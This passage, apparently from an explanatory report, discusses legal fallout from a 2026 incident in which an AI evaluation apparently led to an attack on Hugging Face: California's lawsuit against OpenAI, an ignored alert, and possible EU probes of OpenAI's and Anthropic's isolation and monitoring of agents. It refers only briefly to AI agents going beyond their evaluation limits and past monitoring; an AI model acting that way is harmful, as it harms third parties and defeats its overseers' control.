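Courts may have to decide which safeguards are adequate before any legislature sets a limit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The June 27 alert seems likely to matter because it came two weeks before the attack. If a court ruled that a careful company would have stopped the evaluation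 when the alert came, other developers would have a strong reason to set deadlines for acting on alerts.

OpenAI's later improvements may be weaker evidence. American courts generally don't accept changes made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. A settlement could still make OpenAI's 30-minute targets binding, though only on OpenAI.

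The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters described on December 4. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can largely choose which safeguards they consider "appropriate", as long as they justify their choice. Investigators could examine whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's isolation and monitoring met that standard.

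It could also fail if the AI Act doesn't cover the companies' internal testing. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes such testing, as The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could regulate the agents that customers use but not evaluations like the one in July.
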